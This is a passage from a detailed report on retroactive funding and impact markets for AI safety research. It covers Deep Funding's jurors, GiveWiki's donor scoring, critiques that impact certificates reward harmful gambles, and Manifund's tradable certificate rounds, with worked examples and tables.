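Biases that the jurors share are a bigger problem. If jurors consistently overrate famous projects, contestants earn more when their models overrate them too. Yeung and colleagues argue that traders will ignore such biases if they can't predict them, for example because the jurors' identities are secret. That seems optimistic, since the organisers published 628 comparisons from the trial, which anyone could study to learn what jurors tend to favour. In the next round, one contestant had an AI agent make final changes to his model's values after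 reading the public leaderboard data, as he explains in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. This might improve his score without adding any information about the software.

Niemerg's new tool may also have made the jurors less independent of the models. It showed them an AI-written summary of each project, which they liked very much, and an AI's suggestion of which project to favor and by how much. The suggestions were based on values that Gasquez had calculated, and Niemerg told the AI to depart from them less than 10% of the time. If jurors followed the suggestions, models that resembled Gasquez's would fit their answers better, even if those values were wrong. Three people then decided which of the jurors' comparisons to accept.

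The organisers' main difficulty was finding jurors. A public launch with Buterin's support led to about 50 logins in three months, and about 20 people finished. Most of the useful data came from people the organisers contacted personally. Niemerg recommends requiring every project to supply a juror before it can receive money. These jurors would know the software, but they would also have a stake in the result.

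Gasquez's most basic objection is that Deep Funding has no test of whether it worked. The organisers can measure how well a model predicts the jurors' choices, but not whether the jurors were right about what Ethereum needed. He also asks why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects according to the jurors' comparisons.

If each judgement comparing two safety papers is typically wrong by a factor of eight, as in the trial, and the errors are independent, an organiser would need about 26 judgements of the same pair to bring the typical error down to a factor of 1.5. To compare 100 papers with a single reference paper that accurately, she would need about 2,600 judgements, four times as many as Deep Funding collected in its first nine months.

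## The AI Safety GiveWiki and the problem of harmful projects

Evaluators of safety research are scarce, so an organiser may want to get more use out of each evaluation. Dawn Drescher's AI Safety GiveWiki used evaluations of finished projects to identify donors who had chosen well, then recommended the new projects they were supporting. It grew out of an attempt to build a market in certificates of impact. Critics feared such a market would pay people to take risks that could harm others.

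### The 2022 contest

Drescher and two colleagues launched a platform for their project, Impact Markets, in May 2022. They tested it with a contest for Effective Altruism Forum posts and planned to spend about $10,000 on certificates for the best ones. They left out early investors for legal reasons. Astral Codex Ten described the result as "really just equivalent to giving prizes" to good posts.

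Drescher's *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* explains how the team set its prices. The judges planned to use an app for pairwise comparisons, but Drescher soon gave up on it. If she already thought that posts B and C were worth 10 and 100 times as much as post A, she just divided 100 by 10 and answered that C was worth 10 times as much as B. Her answers were consistent, but she learned nothing from them, so she typed her estimates into a spreadsheet instead.

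To convert these estimates into dollars, the team used the early budgets and output of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to work out what it would cost to hire someone to write a comparable post. Larks had valued the thesis chapter in a similar way in 2015. The team then offered to buy 20% of each post, because that roughly used up the budget. A larger budget would have bought a larger share at the same valuation, whereas in The Impact Purchase a larger budget made the projects look more valuable.

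The prices are still weak evidence of what the posts achieved. When unsure, the team offered low prices and expected authors to bargain, and one did so successfully. Drescher also thought that a funder who values a project at $10 million should feel free to bid $1 million.

The team chose nine posts to reward, on subjects from newborn deaths to the slow spread of good conversations about advanced AI among machine-learning researchers. Most of the authors accepted. The team had expected 40% of the entries to be new, but only three of the 20 valid ones were. The rest had been online before the writing period began.

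Drescher concluded that a market needs early investors. An author who sells a share cheaply before starting probably needs the money, so the sale is evidence that the work would not otherwise have happened. The evidence is imperfect because an author who would have written the post anyway might also sell early to avoid the risk of earning nothing.

### From certificates to donors

The legal obstacles to early investment remained, and the team began to consider helping donors first. A donor can fund a project early, as an investor would, without expecting a profit. In *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)* (2023), Drescher moved trading for dollars to a distant third phase, which would have to wait until the legal problems were solved.

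She also thought that individual donors could fill a gap left by large funders, which make few grants below $50,000 because researching such small projects costs them too much. Some AI safety projects were struggling to raise $2,000. Some individual donors hear about good projects through their jobs or friends, while others have money but only a few hours a year to decide where to give it. Drescher wanted the second group to be able to follow the first.

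According to Drescher's blog, *GiveWiki and the Markets of Impact*, the platform became AI Safety Impact Markets in July 2023 and GiveWiki that October.

### How GiveWiki scores donors

On GiveWiki, evaluators assign credits to finished work. Donors to that work then receive scores, which are higher if the work earned many credits and if they gave early or gave a lot. When high-scoring donors give to a new project, its support score rises, and GiveWiki recommends the projects with the highest support scores.

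Suppose Erin and Frank each gave $1,000 to a paper and $1,000 to a workshop. Erin funded the paper first, and Frank funded the workshop first. Evaluators later give the paper 300 credits and the workshop 60. In this simplified version of the rules, the first donor gets two-thirds of a project's credits and the second gets one-third.

| Donor | From the paper | From the workshop | Donor score |
|---|---|---|---|
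| Erin | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Frank | 100 | 40 | 140 |

Both gave the same amounts to the same projects, but Erin scores higher because she found the better one first. If she now gives $500 to new project A and Frank gives $500 to new project B, A will rank above B. A donor who knows nothing about either project can follow Erin's choice. Once A has produced something, evaluators can assess it and update Erin's score.

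GiveWiki weighted donors by rank rather than by score. Among the 92 donors with positive scores, the top donor would have a weight of 92 and the next a weight of 91. If Erin and Frank held those two places, her 57% lead in score would give her only about 1% more influence. This stops one donor from dominating the recommendations, but it discards most of the information about how much better Erin's choices were than Frank's.

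The process puts no price on finished research, although Drescher describes it as mimicking the price discovery of a for-profit market. The credits are the closest thing to a price, and evaluators assign them directly, before the donors' choices have any effect.

### Ten evaluators and too many papers

In the first rounds, the three team members could agree on evaluations over a call. For the third round, which Drescher (2023) reports in *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023*, they recruited ten outside evaluators, but some turned out not to have time. The evaluators were to score individual outputs, such as papers and recorded talks, and assign credits to whole projects.

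After eight weeks, only ten outputs had more than one evaluation, and only two had more than two. The team dropped these scores and relied on the credits. Two projects had far higher output scores than the rest, but Drescher thought this was mostly because one or two evaluators had overestimated them, much as in the winner's curse.

One evaluator estimated that a social event at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had about 300 times the impact of the video that Drescher used as a reference point. Credits for whole projects varied less. They ranged from 96 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute to 1,768 for FAR AI, an organisation that researches how to make AI systems trustworthy, among 21 projects.

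AI Safety Events, which organised the event at NeurIPS, came second with 1,457 credits. A reader asked whether this score meant it had done about as much good as FAR AI over the past year. Drescher said yes, except that the events dated from 2022.

The credits did not account for cost, partly because the team lacked the data. A project that cost $500,000 could therefore get the same credits as one that achieved as much for $50,000. That suits a retroactive funder who wants to pay for results, but someone choosing where to donate next would want to know the difference in cost.

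### Whose judgement the ranking reflected

In December 2023, Drescher's *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* combined the donations of 220 donors to 88 projects. The top three were FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on international policy in Geneva, and the Alignment Research Center.

This order differed considerably from the ranking by evaluators' credits a month earlier. The Simon Institute had come ninth, and the Alignment Research Center was not among the 21 projects with published credits. AI Safety Events had come second but missed the November recommendations because GiveWiki had too few records of donations to it.

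Only 36 of the 220 donors had supplied their own records. The team imported most of the data from public sources, which favour large funds and well-known organisations. Drescher wrote that the top three donors in the full ranking were the investor Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the defunct Future Fund. She acknowledged that the top recommendations basically showed which projects were popular with effective altruist grantmakers.

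A newcomer who trusts those grantmakers could find this useful. But the platform was supposed to uncover what small donors knew, and a recommendation based on Open Philanthropy's past grants does little to test Open Philanthropy's judgement. Drescher directed people who wanted less orthodox choices to projects such as Pour Demain and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which scored 209 with little or no help from professional grantmakers. The top three projects scored 212 or 213.

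Twenty-two projects scored between 186 and 213. Drescher found such small differences plausible because AI safety is so uncertain, though weighting donors by rank may also have contributed. She attributed the large drop after the 22nd project mostly to missing data.

### Stated budgets and money given

GiveWiki invited experienced donors to become "project scouts" by registering their donations, and promised them influence over other people's giving. At the beginning of October 2023, 38 donors had stated a combined budget of $391,000. By the end of the month, the total was $614,401 from about 50 donors, and it passed $700,000 before the end of the year.

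These were approximate annual budgets, and the donors had not committed them to any project on the platform. In *Regrant up to $600,000 with GiveWiki*, Drescher told prospective scouts that they might move "probably < 10%" of the total, or at most about $61,000. At the time, only 14 users were trying to inform the recommendations.

There is very little evidence that GiveWiki led to any donations. It asked people who followed its recommendations to record this with their donations, and in January 2024 it surveyed its users. Drescher had contacted more than 500 people over about a year, and about 50 of them expressed interest. Five of those 50 answered a feedback survey, and none had used the platform. The other 45 or so may have donated through it, but she doesn't appear to have published a total for donations.

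Drescher thought that AI safety had too few donors, and that those she reached already knew of enough good projects to use up their budgets. If she was right, better recommendations alone would not have helped much.

In April 2024, GiveWiki reopened to all causes. Drescher had said that she would keep it running in case AI safety became mainstream or another billionaire started funding it. An unofficial copy of its front page, *Your Crowdsourced Charity Evaluator*, from December 2025 still shows the $700,000 figure from two years earlier. Drescher's forum posts from 2025 are about other subjects, such as rights for AI systems. The site may still be online, but it seems to have stopped publishing new evaluations.

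### Gambling with other people's safety

The strongest criticism of the original plan came while the 2022 contest was still open. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) argued that certificates reward people for taking risks with other people's safety. (Cotton-Barratt was one of the buyers in The Impact Purchase.) The owners of a certificate can sell it at a profit if the project does good, but if the project does terrible harm, the certificate is worth nothing, the same as if the project had done nothing.

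Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 90% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−50) = −35,

so nobody should start it. But if a funder will pay 100 for a success and nothing for a failure, the certificate is worth

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10.

An investor would pay more for the risky project's certificate than for the certificate of a project certain to do 8 units of good. If the possible harm were 5,000 units instead of 50, the risky project's certificate would still be worth 10. In general, when *V* is a project's uncertain value, its certificate sells for the average of max(*V*, 0), which is higher than the average of *V* whenever harm is possible.

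Investors who know that the project is harmful can't correct this price, even by short selling, which means betting that the price will fall. As a commenter pointed out, a certificate with a 10% chance of selling for $1 million is worth $100,000 whatever people think of the project, so anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average. Prices could therefore predict funders' payments perfectly and still be high for a project that everyone expects to do harm.

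Ofer and Cotton-Barratt add that a certificate's price depends on the future funder willing to pay the most. If nine funders consider a project reckless and a tenth would pay $50,000 for it, the owners can sell to the tenth. Ordinary grants have a similar weakness, because a bad project needs only one misguided funder, but certificates also let the owners profit from a lucky result.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

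Ofer and Cotton-Barratt worry most about fields such as AI safety, where well-meant projects can shorten the time until advanced AI or intensify competition between laboratories. For example, a training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably might prevent accidents, but it might also help companies sell more powerful models sooner. If the method turns out well, its author and investors get paid, but if it turns out badly, most of the harm falls on people who never bought a certificate.

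The argument assumes that funders can recognise harm afterwards, but the dispute over RLHF makes this doubtful. If funders mistook one harmful result in five for a success and paid the full 100 for it, the certificate in the example would be worth 28 instead of 10.

GiveWiki's evaluators faced this problem on a small scale. One worried that a paper on using written feedback to improve AI-generated code had done harm by advancing AI capabilities. In the 2022 contest, Drescher leaned slightly towards considering one post harmful and excluded it from the rewards, so its author lost a possible payment but didn't owe a penalty.

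Donor scores can have the same flaw, because GiveWiki adds up a donor's scores from different projects and all 21 published credit totals were positive. If evaluators never give scores below zero, a donor who backs ten reckless projects, one of which succeeds, can outrank a donor who backed a single modest success. The higher-ranked donor gains only influence, which is probably less tempting than money, though Drescher hoped to eventually make the credits tradable for dollars.

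### Paying for the value expected at the outset

Drescher's main answer was a rule called Attributed Impact, under which a funder never pays more for a project than its expected value before it began. The gamble in the example had an expected value of −35, so its owners would get nothing even if it succeeded, and investors would have no reason to back it.

In this simple form, the rule also discourages worthwhile projects that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose a project costs 50 and has a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, with no risk of harm. Its expected value is 100, so it is well worth funding. But if 100 is also the most anyone will pay after a success, the certificate is worth only 10 in advance, and investors won't fund the project. A funder could avoid this by using the rule only to reject projects that looked harmful at the start, and paying the others for what they achieved.

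She would still have to judge how the project looked at the start after learning how it ended. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect hindsight bias to make successful gambles look safer than they were. A defender of impact markets replied that retroactive funders know more than ordinary ones and can learn to correct for the bias. That may work for a project with obvious dangers, but it is harder for one like the founding of OpenAI, because people still disagree about whether it looked good or bad in advance. The rule also requires some of the forecasting that retroactive funding was meant to avoid.

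Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also mention a possible loophole, in which someone starts a safe project and later adds a risky part. Drescher's team replied that the certificate would then describe a different project from the one that took place. A funder would still have to notice the change.

### Screening, and funders who refuse

An organiser can keep dangerous projects off the market. Drescher's team limited its contest to forum posts, which it considered unlikely to do extreme harm, and could hide certificates or shut down the site. A critic replied that a post can also spread dangerous information, and recommended banning posts on AI and biological risks from the contest. The team thought this unusually cautious, since other contests on the forum did not exclude these topics. A market for AI safety research could not adopt such a ban.

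Screening works only if someone controls the market, which is why Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were especially worried about decentralised markets. Someone must also predict the harm from each project before allowing it to raise money.

Careful funders can also announce that they will never pay for reckless projects that happened to succeed, but how much this helps depends on how many other funders do the same. If investors in the example see a 20% chance that some careless funder will pay 100 for a success, the certificate is worth 2, so they would still back a project that costs 1. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expect careless funders to be common because "buy impact that you like" is a simpler rule than Attributed Impact and will probably spread more easily.

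Drescher's team replied that anyone with money and an audience can already reward reckless work, and that few investors would put much money into a project on the chance that such a person would turn up. The team also noted that prize contests have long carried the same risk without routinely causing catastrophes. That record is fair evidence about frequent, visible disasters but provides little evidence about very rare ones.

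Others compared impact markets to ordinary businesses, whose owners can also profit from success without paying for all the harm they cause, and added that buyers of certificates at least intend to do good. A critic replied that impact markets should be compared with existing charitable funding instead. Projects that could raise money only through an impact market are those that every ordinary funder has passed over. Some are good projects that funders overlooked, but others were rejected as dangerous, and the market would finance both.

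Ofer and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that launching impact markets would do more harm than good at that point. They applied the same reasoning to people who build such markets, who could sell the credit for a success but would not have to pay for a disaster. They therefore recommended funding this work only through grants made in advance.

### Deposits and insurance

In the comments on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's post, a reader suggested another way to deter harmful projects. Everyone who wants retroactive funding would pay a deposit, which the funder would destroy if the project did harm. In the example, the certificate brings in 10 on average, and its owners lose an average of 0.9*D* from a deposit of *D*. A deposit of just over 11 is therefore enough to make the gamble unprofitable, even though the possible harm is 50. With a deposit of 50, the owners' expected loss is 35, the same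 as the world's.

But a deposit that large would also exclude researchers with good projects and little money. Another commenter expected traders to move to markets that did not require deposits, although charitable funders might refuse to buy there.

Insurance could replace a large deposit with a smaller premium. Each project would need a policy that paid the full cost of any harm, which a trusted board would judge later. A fair premium for the gamble in the example is 0.9 × 50, or 45, which is far more than its certificate is worth. Insurers would have a reason to predict harm accurately, and the board would have to assess only the projects that seemed to have gone wrong. Researchers would need to buy the policy before they started, when few are thinking about selling their impact.

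The losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed any insurer's assets. One commenter also doubted that markets can price such risks at all, because bankruptcy usually removes traders who are badly wrong, but would do so too late when catastrophes are very rare.

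## Manifund's tradable impact certificates

Manifund, a charity that grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, accepted early investors a year after Drescher's team had excluded them. Lawyers had advised that impact markets were legal if they admitted only accredited investors, meaning people who have over $1 million or earn at least $200,000 a year. Scott Alexander wasn't completely reassured, because he thought the lawyers had worked for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had recently collapsed.

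Alexander wanted to run his blog's grants programme with certificates like those of The Impact Purchase, and he and Manifold first tried the idea in a small round. Every project had to be about forecasting, so the round put no price on AI safety research. But unlike the earlier experiments, it had founders, investors and a final buyer.

### How investors bought shares

Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* set out the rules in early 2023. Founders described their projects and asked for between $250 and $20,000. Investors bought shares in March, founders worked until 1 September, and Alexander then made an offer for each certificate. An investor who disliked the offer could keep her shares or look for another buyer.

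Alexander originally planned to divide a fixed sum, normally $20,000, in proportion to what the projects were worth. Three projects worth $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000 would have received $14,000, $4,000 and $2,000. Instead, he offered the dollar values that a panel of judges chose.

Each investor in the opening auction stated how much she would invest and the highest valuation of the whole project she would accept. Manifund's *Impact certificates* gives an example in which a research team needs at least $5,000.

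| Investor | Money offered | Highest valuation accepted | Share at $8,000 | Share at $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | $1,000 | $10,000 | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Hugo | $3,000 | $8,000 | 37.5% | 50% |
| Iris | $2,000 | $6,000 | – | 33.3% |

Manifund takes the bids in order, from the highest valuation down, until it has sold all the shares. Everyone pays the valuation in the last successful bid. At a valuation of $8,000, Gina and Hugo could buy only half of the project between them. At $6,000, the three investors have exactly enough money to buy all of it, so the team receives $6,000. A fourth investor, who would accept a valuation of at most $5,000, gets no shares.

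Bidders here can sometimes gain by bidding less than they think a project is worth, unlike under Vickrey's rule, because a winning bid sets the price. Suppose Iris thinks the project is worth $6,000. If she bids that amount, she wins a third of it but makes no profit. If she bids $5,001 instead, Gina and Hugo's money buys about 80% of the project, and Iris gets the remaining 20% for about $1,000. Her shares are worth $1,200 to her, so she gains $200, while the team raises about $1,000 less.

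### From investment to payment

OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for university students, was one of the round's successes. Saul Munn, one of its three founders, kept 22% of the shares, and three investors bought the rest. The largest investor, Domenic Denicola, paid $3,306 for about 66%, which valued the whole tournament at $5,000.

The first tournament attracted 31 competitors, and the founders were soon planning three more. Denicola gave them advice and introduced them to a colleague at Google, who travelled to Boston to speak. The organisers finally valued the certificate at $9,200. Munn received $2,024 for his 22%, and Denicola received $6,072, a profit of 84%.

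Denicola would have lost money, however, under the organisers' original rule, which was to pay the median valuation of five judges. By that measure, only one of the 18 funded projects made a profit. Alexander and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold who ran Manifund, then chose to pay more for OPTIC and Manifolio, two projects they especially liked. Manifolio is a tool that calculates how much to bet on Manifold's play-money markets. The increases seem to have added $10,000 in total, which would mean the two original medians averaged $4,200.

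| Project | Value of all shares at investors' price | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality classes at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC | $5,000 | $9,200 |
| Manifolio | $5,300 | $9,200 |
| Study of forecasts of long-run effects | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Base Rate Times | No sale; founder's minimum was $20,000 | $6,000 |

Astral Codex Ten reports that investors spent $33,220 on the 18 projects, and that the organisers valued the projects at $21,125 before the two increases and $31,125 after them. Founders had kept some of the shares, so not all of this money went to investors. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio alone were due $4,324, which left at most $26,801 for investors, a combined loss of at least 19%.

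Part of this loss was predictable. Alexander had warned before the auction that he would probably spend only $20,000, and that investors would lose money on average if they put in more than that. One investment also distorted the totals. The best-funded project, a plan to subsidise betting on the prediction market Polymarket, raised $8,000, and Chen pointed out in the comments that $7,400 of it came from a member of the founder's family. Without that money, investors spent about $26,000.

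The auction prices were often poor guides to the final values. Max Morawski, who taught the Maryland classes, sold the entire project to a single investor for $300. He had expected about ten students and got 60. The investor made 25 times his money, and Morawski had no shares left. (Alexander invited him to ask for some of his other expenses back.)

The founder of the Base Rate Times, a news site based on prediction markets, made the opposite mistake by setting a minimum valuation of $20,000, and nobody invested. He built the site anyway with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. An investor at his price would have lost 70%. Alexander noted that in an ordinary grants round, the founder could have asked for the cost of the work, up to $6,000, and the grant would have turned out well. Instead he received nothing, because only projects that had raised money were eligible for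 payment. Chen later regretted this rule and planned to change it.

One of the market's builders suggested that the auctions may have set prices badly because there were few investors and they weren't trying very hard to make a profit.

### What the judges were valuing

The judges had to decide what a successful project was worth, and the Maryland classes show how widely estimates could vary. Alexander supposed that the classes would run for three years and that 5% of the students would become committed effective altruists or rationalists. That would be nine people, about four of whom would not have found the movement otherwise. If one of the four pledged a tenth of her income to charity and another had a useful career, each might produce $100,000 in value. He considered valuing the project at $100,000, although by his own figures the two would produce $200,000. He and most of the other judges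 then settled on a value between $5,000 and $10,000.

He had reasons to go lower, since the classes were barely about forecasting and such calculations make teaching look far better than anything else. But the certificate's final price was less than a tenth of the only explicit estimate of the project's social value.

Chen's notes, Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, help explain where such prices came from. He wrote that a project's impact had influenced him less than the money it had raised, the hours its founder had spent and the cost of hiring someone to do the same work. He could imagine someone persuading him to double or halve any valuation, though he was more confident of his ranking. Much of the time, he was just checking whether founders had delivered what they promised.

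One founder, whose budget was $540, had promised code, models, data and a paper but had published none of them by the deadline. A six-month limit makes it hard to judge slow projects that are going well. One commenter argued that a fixed payment date steers investors towards work that shows quick results, and that a market for research on existential risk would need much later payment dates.

### When one judge says $50,000

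Devansh Mehta, who later helped run Deep Funding, was building an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Four of the five judges recommended fairly low payments. Marcus Abramovitch, chosen as a judge because he was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median recommendation was $1,000.

If the organisers had paid the mean, the payment would have been at least $10,400. Abramovitch's vote alone would have contributed $10,000, and because the median was $1,000, at least two of the other four wrote $1,000 or more, which would have added at least $400.

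In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Abramovitch explained that he saw a 5% to 10% chance of the project being worth over $1 million. He was trying to value results instead of costs, which was also why he had given many projects nothing. Chen thought $50,000 was a crazy price for some design mock-ups and a little code.

The choice between median and mean depends on why judges disagree. Suppose Abramovitch saw a 5% chance of a $1 million benefit and the other four judges each saw a 0.1% chance. He would value the project at $50,000 and they would each value it at $1,000, so the median would be $1,000. But a funder who trusted all five equally would average their probabilities to get 1.08% and value the project at $10,800, which is the mean of their valuations. The median ignores how strongly a minority believes in a project. This is a serious drawback for safety research, where the best reason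 to fund a project may be a small chance of a very large benefit.

If the payment is the mean of the judges' figures, though, a judge who is careless or has a stake in the project can add $10,000 to it by entering $50,000. Chen invested in Manifolio, judged it, helped pay for its certificate, and had co-founded the company whose website it served. Alexander decided not to worry about such conflicts of interest in a test, but a larger round would need a firmer rule.

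Alexander felt that he had failed Mehta, because the project was unfinished and the judges had to predict its future, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid. Alexander let Mehta and his main investor choose between taking the $1,000 and keeping the certificate to sell to him once the project was over, for between $0 and $10,000. If success would earn the full $10,000 and failure nothing, waiting makes sense only if the chance of success is above 10%. Even Abramovitch put the chance of the million-dollar outcome at no more than 10%, though a smaller success might also have earned something.

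Another commenter noticed that nearly all the investors had lost money because the payouts used the median of the judges' valuations. If each judge could have bought certificates at his own valuation, nine of the 18 projects would have made money before the increases, instead of one. This was the winner's curse again, since the most optimistic bidders had won the shares and then had to sell them at the median of five valuations.

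### "Would Scott like this?"

Founders had rated their own projects, and when asked to do the same for the experiment, Alexander gave it four out of ten. The market had worked in that projects got funded, nobody found a loophole and nobody complained of being cheated. But he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices, which he called "pretty damning" because the market was meant to fund projects that its final buyers would like. For instance, the judges couldn't see why the Polymarket subsidies were better than the many markets already running there.

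Investors knew which buyer they had to please. Denicola wrote that his first test was "Would Scott like this?", which led him to Manifolio and the study of long-run forecasts. His other test was whether a project would have a big impact if it succeeded. With only one buyer, an investor's payment depends on the first test. A certificate's price before the deadline is therefore a forecast of what that buyer will like, and it would be just as high if the buyer had bad taste.

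This also makes funding more expensive. One commenter pointed out that investors will demand extra profit for the risk of misjudging the buyer, and that the buyer pays them for information he already had. Another suggested that the judges publish their first impressions of every project before the auction, which might have saved the $8,000 spent on Polymarket. Alexander replied that his previous grants programme had received about 500 applications, and that commenting on them all would take longer than judging them the usual way.

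His preferred solution was to have many buyers. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of liking a successful project enough to pay $10,000 for its certificate. With one funder, the certificate is worth $3,000 on average. With five funders whose tastes are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will want it, so it is worth about $8,300. An investor can then rely more on her own judgement, because at least one funder is likely to share it. But AI safety funders' tastes are far from independent, and each extra buyer makes it more likely that someone will buy the certificate of a harmful project.

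Some investors were happier with the round than Alexander was. One, who had raised $85 million from venture capitalists for other businesses, rated it nine out of ten even though his $2,000 investment had fallen to $1,489. He argued that the organisers had received $31,000 worth of work for $31,000 without taking any risk, and that investors who lost money would naturally bid less next time. His prediction may be right, but nobody has tested it by repeating the round with the same investors.

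### Essays, monthly offers and automatic trading

Manifund tested several other versions over the next year, including one that covered AI directly. In 2023, it invited entrants in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest to sell shares in their possible prizes. Manifund counted five essays with certificates, none of which won, and rated the attempt two out of ten. The essays were already written when investors could buy shares, so the money financed no new work.

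For a fund that rewarded projects useful to Manifold's users, Manifund made offers for certificates every month instead of once at the end. No founder or investor accepted one before the last round, because each offer covered only the work done so far, while the certificate also included any future work. The evaluators got tired of evaluating, and the final results came a month late.

This fund also used an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which people can buy or sell. The market maker increased trading, but Manifund found that all the certificates were overpriced. Traders couldn't sell short, so anyone who thought a project was worth less than its price had no way to bet against it. The best projects raised no money in advance, and Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

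### The 2024 round and its promised buyers

Alexander's next grants programme, ACX Grants 2024, gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects. Applicants he turned down could offer certificates instead, and they eventually did so for more than 50 proposals, on subjects from biotechnology to AI alignment. Anyone could invest this time, but investors could spend their returns only on charity.

The market might have been especially useful for AI safety. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he could not properly evaluate several alignment applications and had mostly wanted to avoid the subject, though he made two alignment grants totalling $99,000. Five funders had agreed to consider buying certificates. Two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, regularly pay for AI safety work. The others were the Animal Welfare Fund, the Effective Altruism Infrastructure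 Fund and ACX Grants 2025.

Investors funded 12 projects with about $50,000, at prices that valued the projects at about $200,000 altogether. The founders had therefore sold about a quarter of the shares, and investors as a group would break even only if the funders later valued the projects at about $200,000 too. According to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, the funded projects included the first year of AI Safety Tokyo.

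Because few people invested, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave most of them $500 each of a donor's money to spend on certificates. They allocated about $17,000, a third of the total, and wrote thoughtful comments that founders appreciated. But they were investing somebody else's money and had to give away any profits, so they had much less reason to be careful than a venture capitalist. Some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit, and some found the auction extremely confusing.

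The projects with certificates were also, by design, ones that Alexander had passed over. Manifund acknowledged that most of the obviously good projects had already received grants.

The funders had not agreed on a pricing method. Alexander suggested dividing the grant they would have made beforehand by the project's chance of success, as with the $20,000 conference. But Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* let each funder choose a method.

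A commenter on Manifund's announcement worried about funders paying full value for certificates. Suppose Alice has a project that costs $1 and is certain to be worth $10 to a funder. If the funder gives her a $1 grant, it gets $10 of value for $1. If it buys the certificate for $10 instead, it gains nothing overall. Under Alexander's method it would pay only $1, since success is certain. This solves the funder's problem, but the price then reflects only the project's cost and risk, not how much the project was worth to the funder.

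Other readers replied that Alexander had already had the chance to fund these projects cheaply. They argued that an investor who profited from a project he had rejected had found value he missed, and deserved to be rewarded for it. The first commenter still worried that investors might count on one pricing method while funders used the other.

Manifund planned to send the funders progress reports at the end of 2024 and collect their offers. There seems to be no public record of any of the five buying a certificate. A December 2025 copy of Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* still lists 40 active projects, some with direct grants, and shows no retroactive payments. A reader researching retroactive funding later asked on *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*, Manifund's appeal to investors, how the round was going and got no reply. ACX Grants 2025, one of the promised buyers, ran as an ordinary programme.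 It funded 42 of 654 applications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

The funders may have bought certificates without announcing it. But the only public prices from the round so far are those that investors paid at the start, so outsiders can't tell what the finished projects, including those on AI safety, were worth to the funders.

### Companies instead of certificates

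By spring 2024, Manifund was "less excited" about certificates and had not found a case in which they led to better funding decisions. *What happened to impact markets?* (Chen, 2026) gives a fuller account. Earlier that year, Chen had proposed a session on the subject for a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up.

Manifund originally planned to run small tests and use the results to persuade larger funders. Chen now thinks that small tests can't do this, because the system isn't worth its complications at that scale. Few people can judge early projects as well as a good startup investor, and coordinating founders, investors and funders takes a lot of work. Investors choosing among $5,000 projects can't earn enough to justify much research. The tests were also slow, and Manifund had so little to do in the six months between the first auction and the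 judging that it took up regranting, in which donors give experts budgets to spend as they see fit. Regranting became a large part of its work.

He also suggests that many charitable founders should set up companies. A company already has shares, and courts have long experience with disputes about who owns them. Small charitable funds could buy shares early, and large funders could later pay the company a prize for good work or buy its services. In 2025, ACX Grants similarly planned to replace some of its grants with agreements that would give it a claim on future shares if a project became a startup.

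Suppose a fund buys 10% of a new safety-testing company for $50,000, and a large donor later awards the company $1 million for its research. If the company distributes the whole prize, the fund receives $100,000, as it would from a certificate. But the company may prefer to spend the money on its next project, and the fund's return would then depend on that project too. Because the shares are a claim on everything the company will ever do, their price wouldn't show what the finished research was worth. One would have to look at the prize for that, and the donor would still have to decide how large to make it.

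Alexander raised another difficulty in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*. Companies with charitable aims can already approach venture capitalists. If these experts invest, the company doesn't need a charity's money, and if they refuse, the charity should wonder why. This applies less to safety research that would never attract customers, but such research is hard to run as a company.

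Chen still calls impact markets the best way yet found to coordinate philanthropy at scale, and he thinks AI models may now make it cheaper to price unusual assets. Since many leading AI safety organisations are nonprofits and can't sell shares, he plans to start with demonstrations that use pretend money. Manifund would publish its own estimates of impact, first for funds that support AI safety and perhaps later for the organisations they pay. If donors came to trust these estimates, real payments could follow.

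One reader objected that most work an impact market pays for would have happened anyway, and that the market creates little incentive unless people are certain somebody will pay for good work. The reader suggested limiting a market to a small group, such as graduates of one fellowship, giving successful grantees extra money to use however they like, or paying generously for large amounts of work that applicants had already done.

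Chen liked all three ideas but thought that a narrow enough market would turn into a prize. He also hoped that early funders would get their money back, but unrestricted grants to successful organisations don't repay them. He wrote that Manifund had never made a really large payment for past work. It has little money of its own and would need a donor who wanted to try.

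## Setting the rules of a round for past AI safety research

An organiser who wants to pay for finished safety research can learn from seven earlier cases. If a case had several rounds, the table describes one of the best-documented rounds.

| Case | Buyer | Evaluators | Payment rule | Delay | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's patent buyout | A government | Rival companies, through their bids | Auction price times a markup | Set by the inventor | None | Remained a proposal |
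| The Impact Purchase | Christiano, Grace and two others | The buyers | Reverse auction, then haggling | Varied | $10,000 promised | Seven known prices for three projects |
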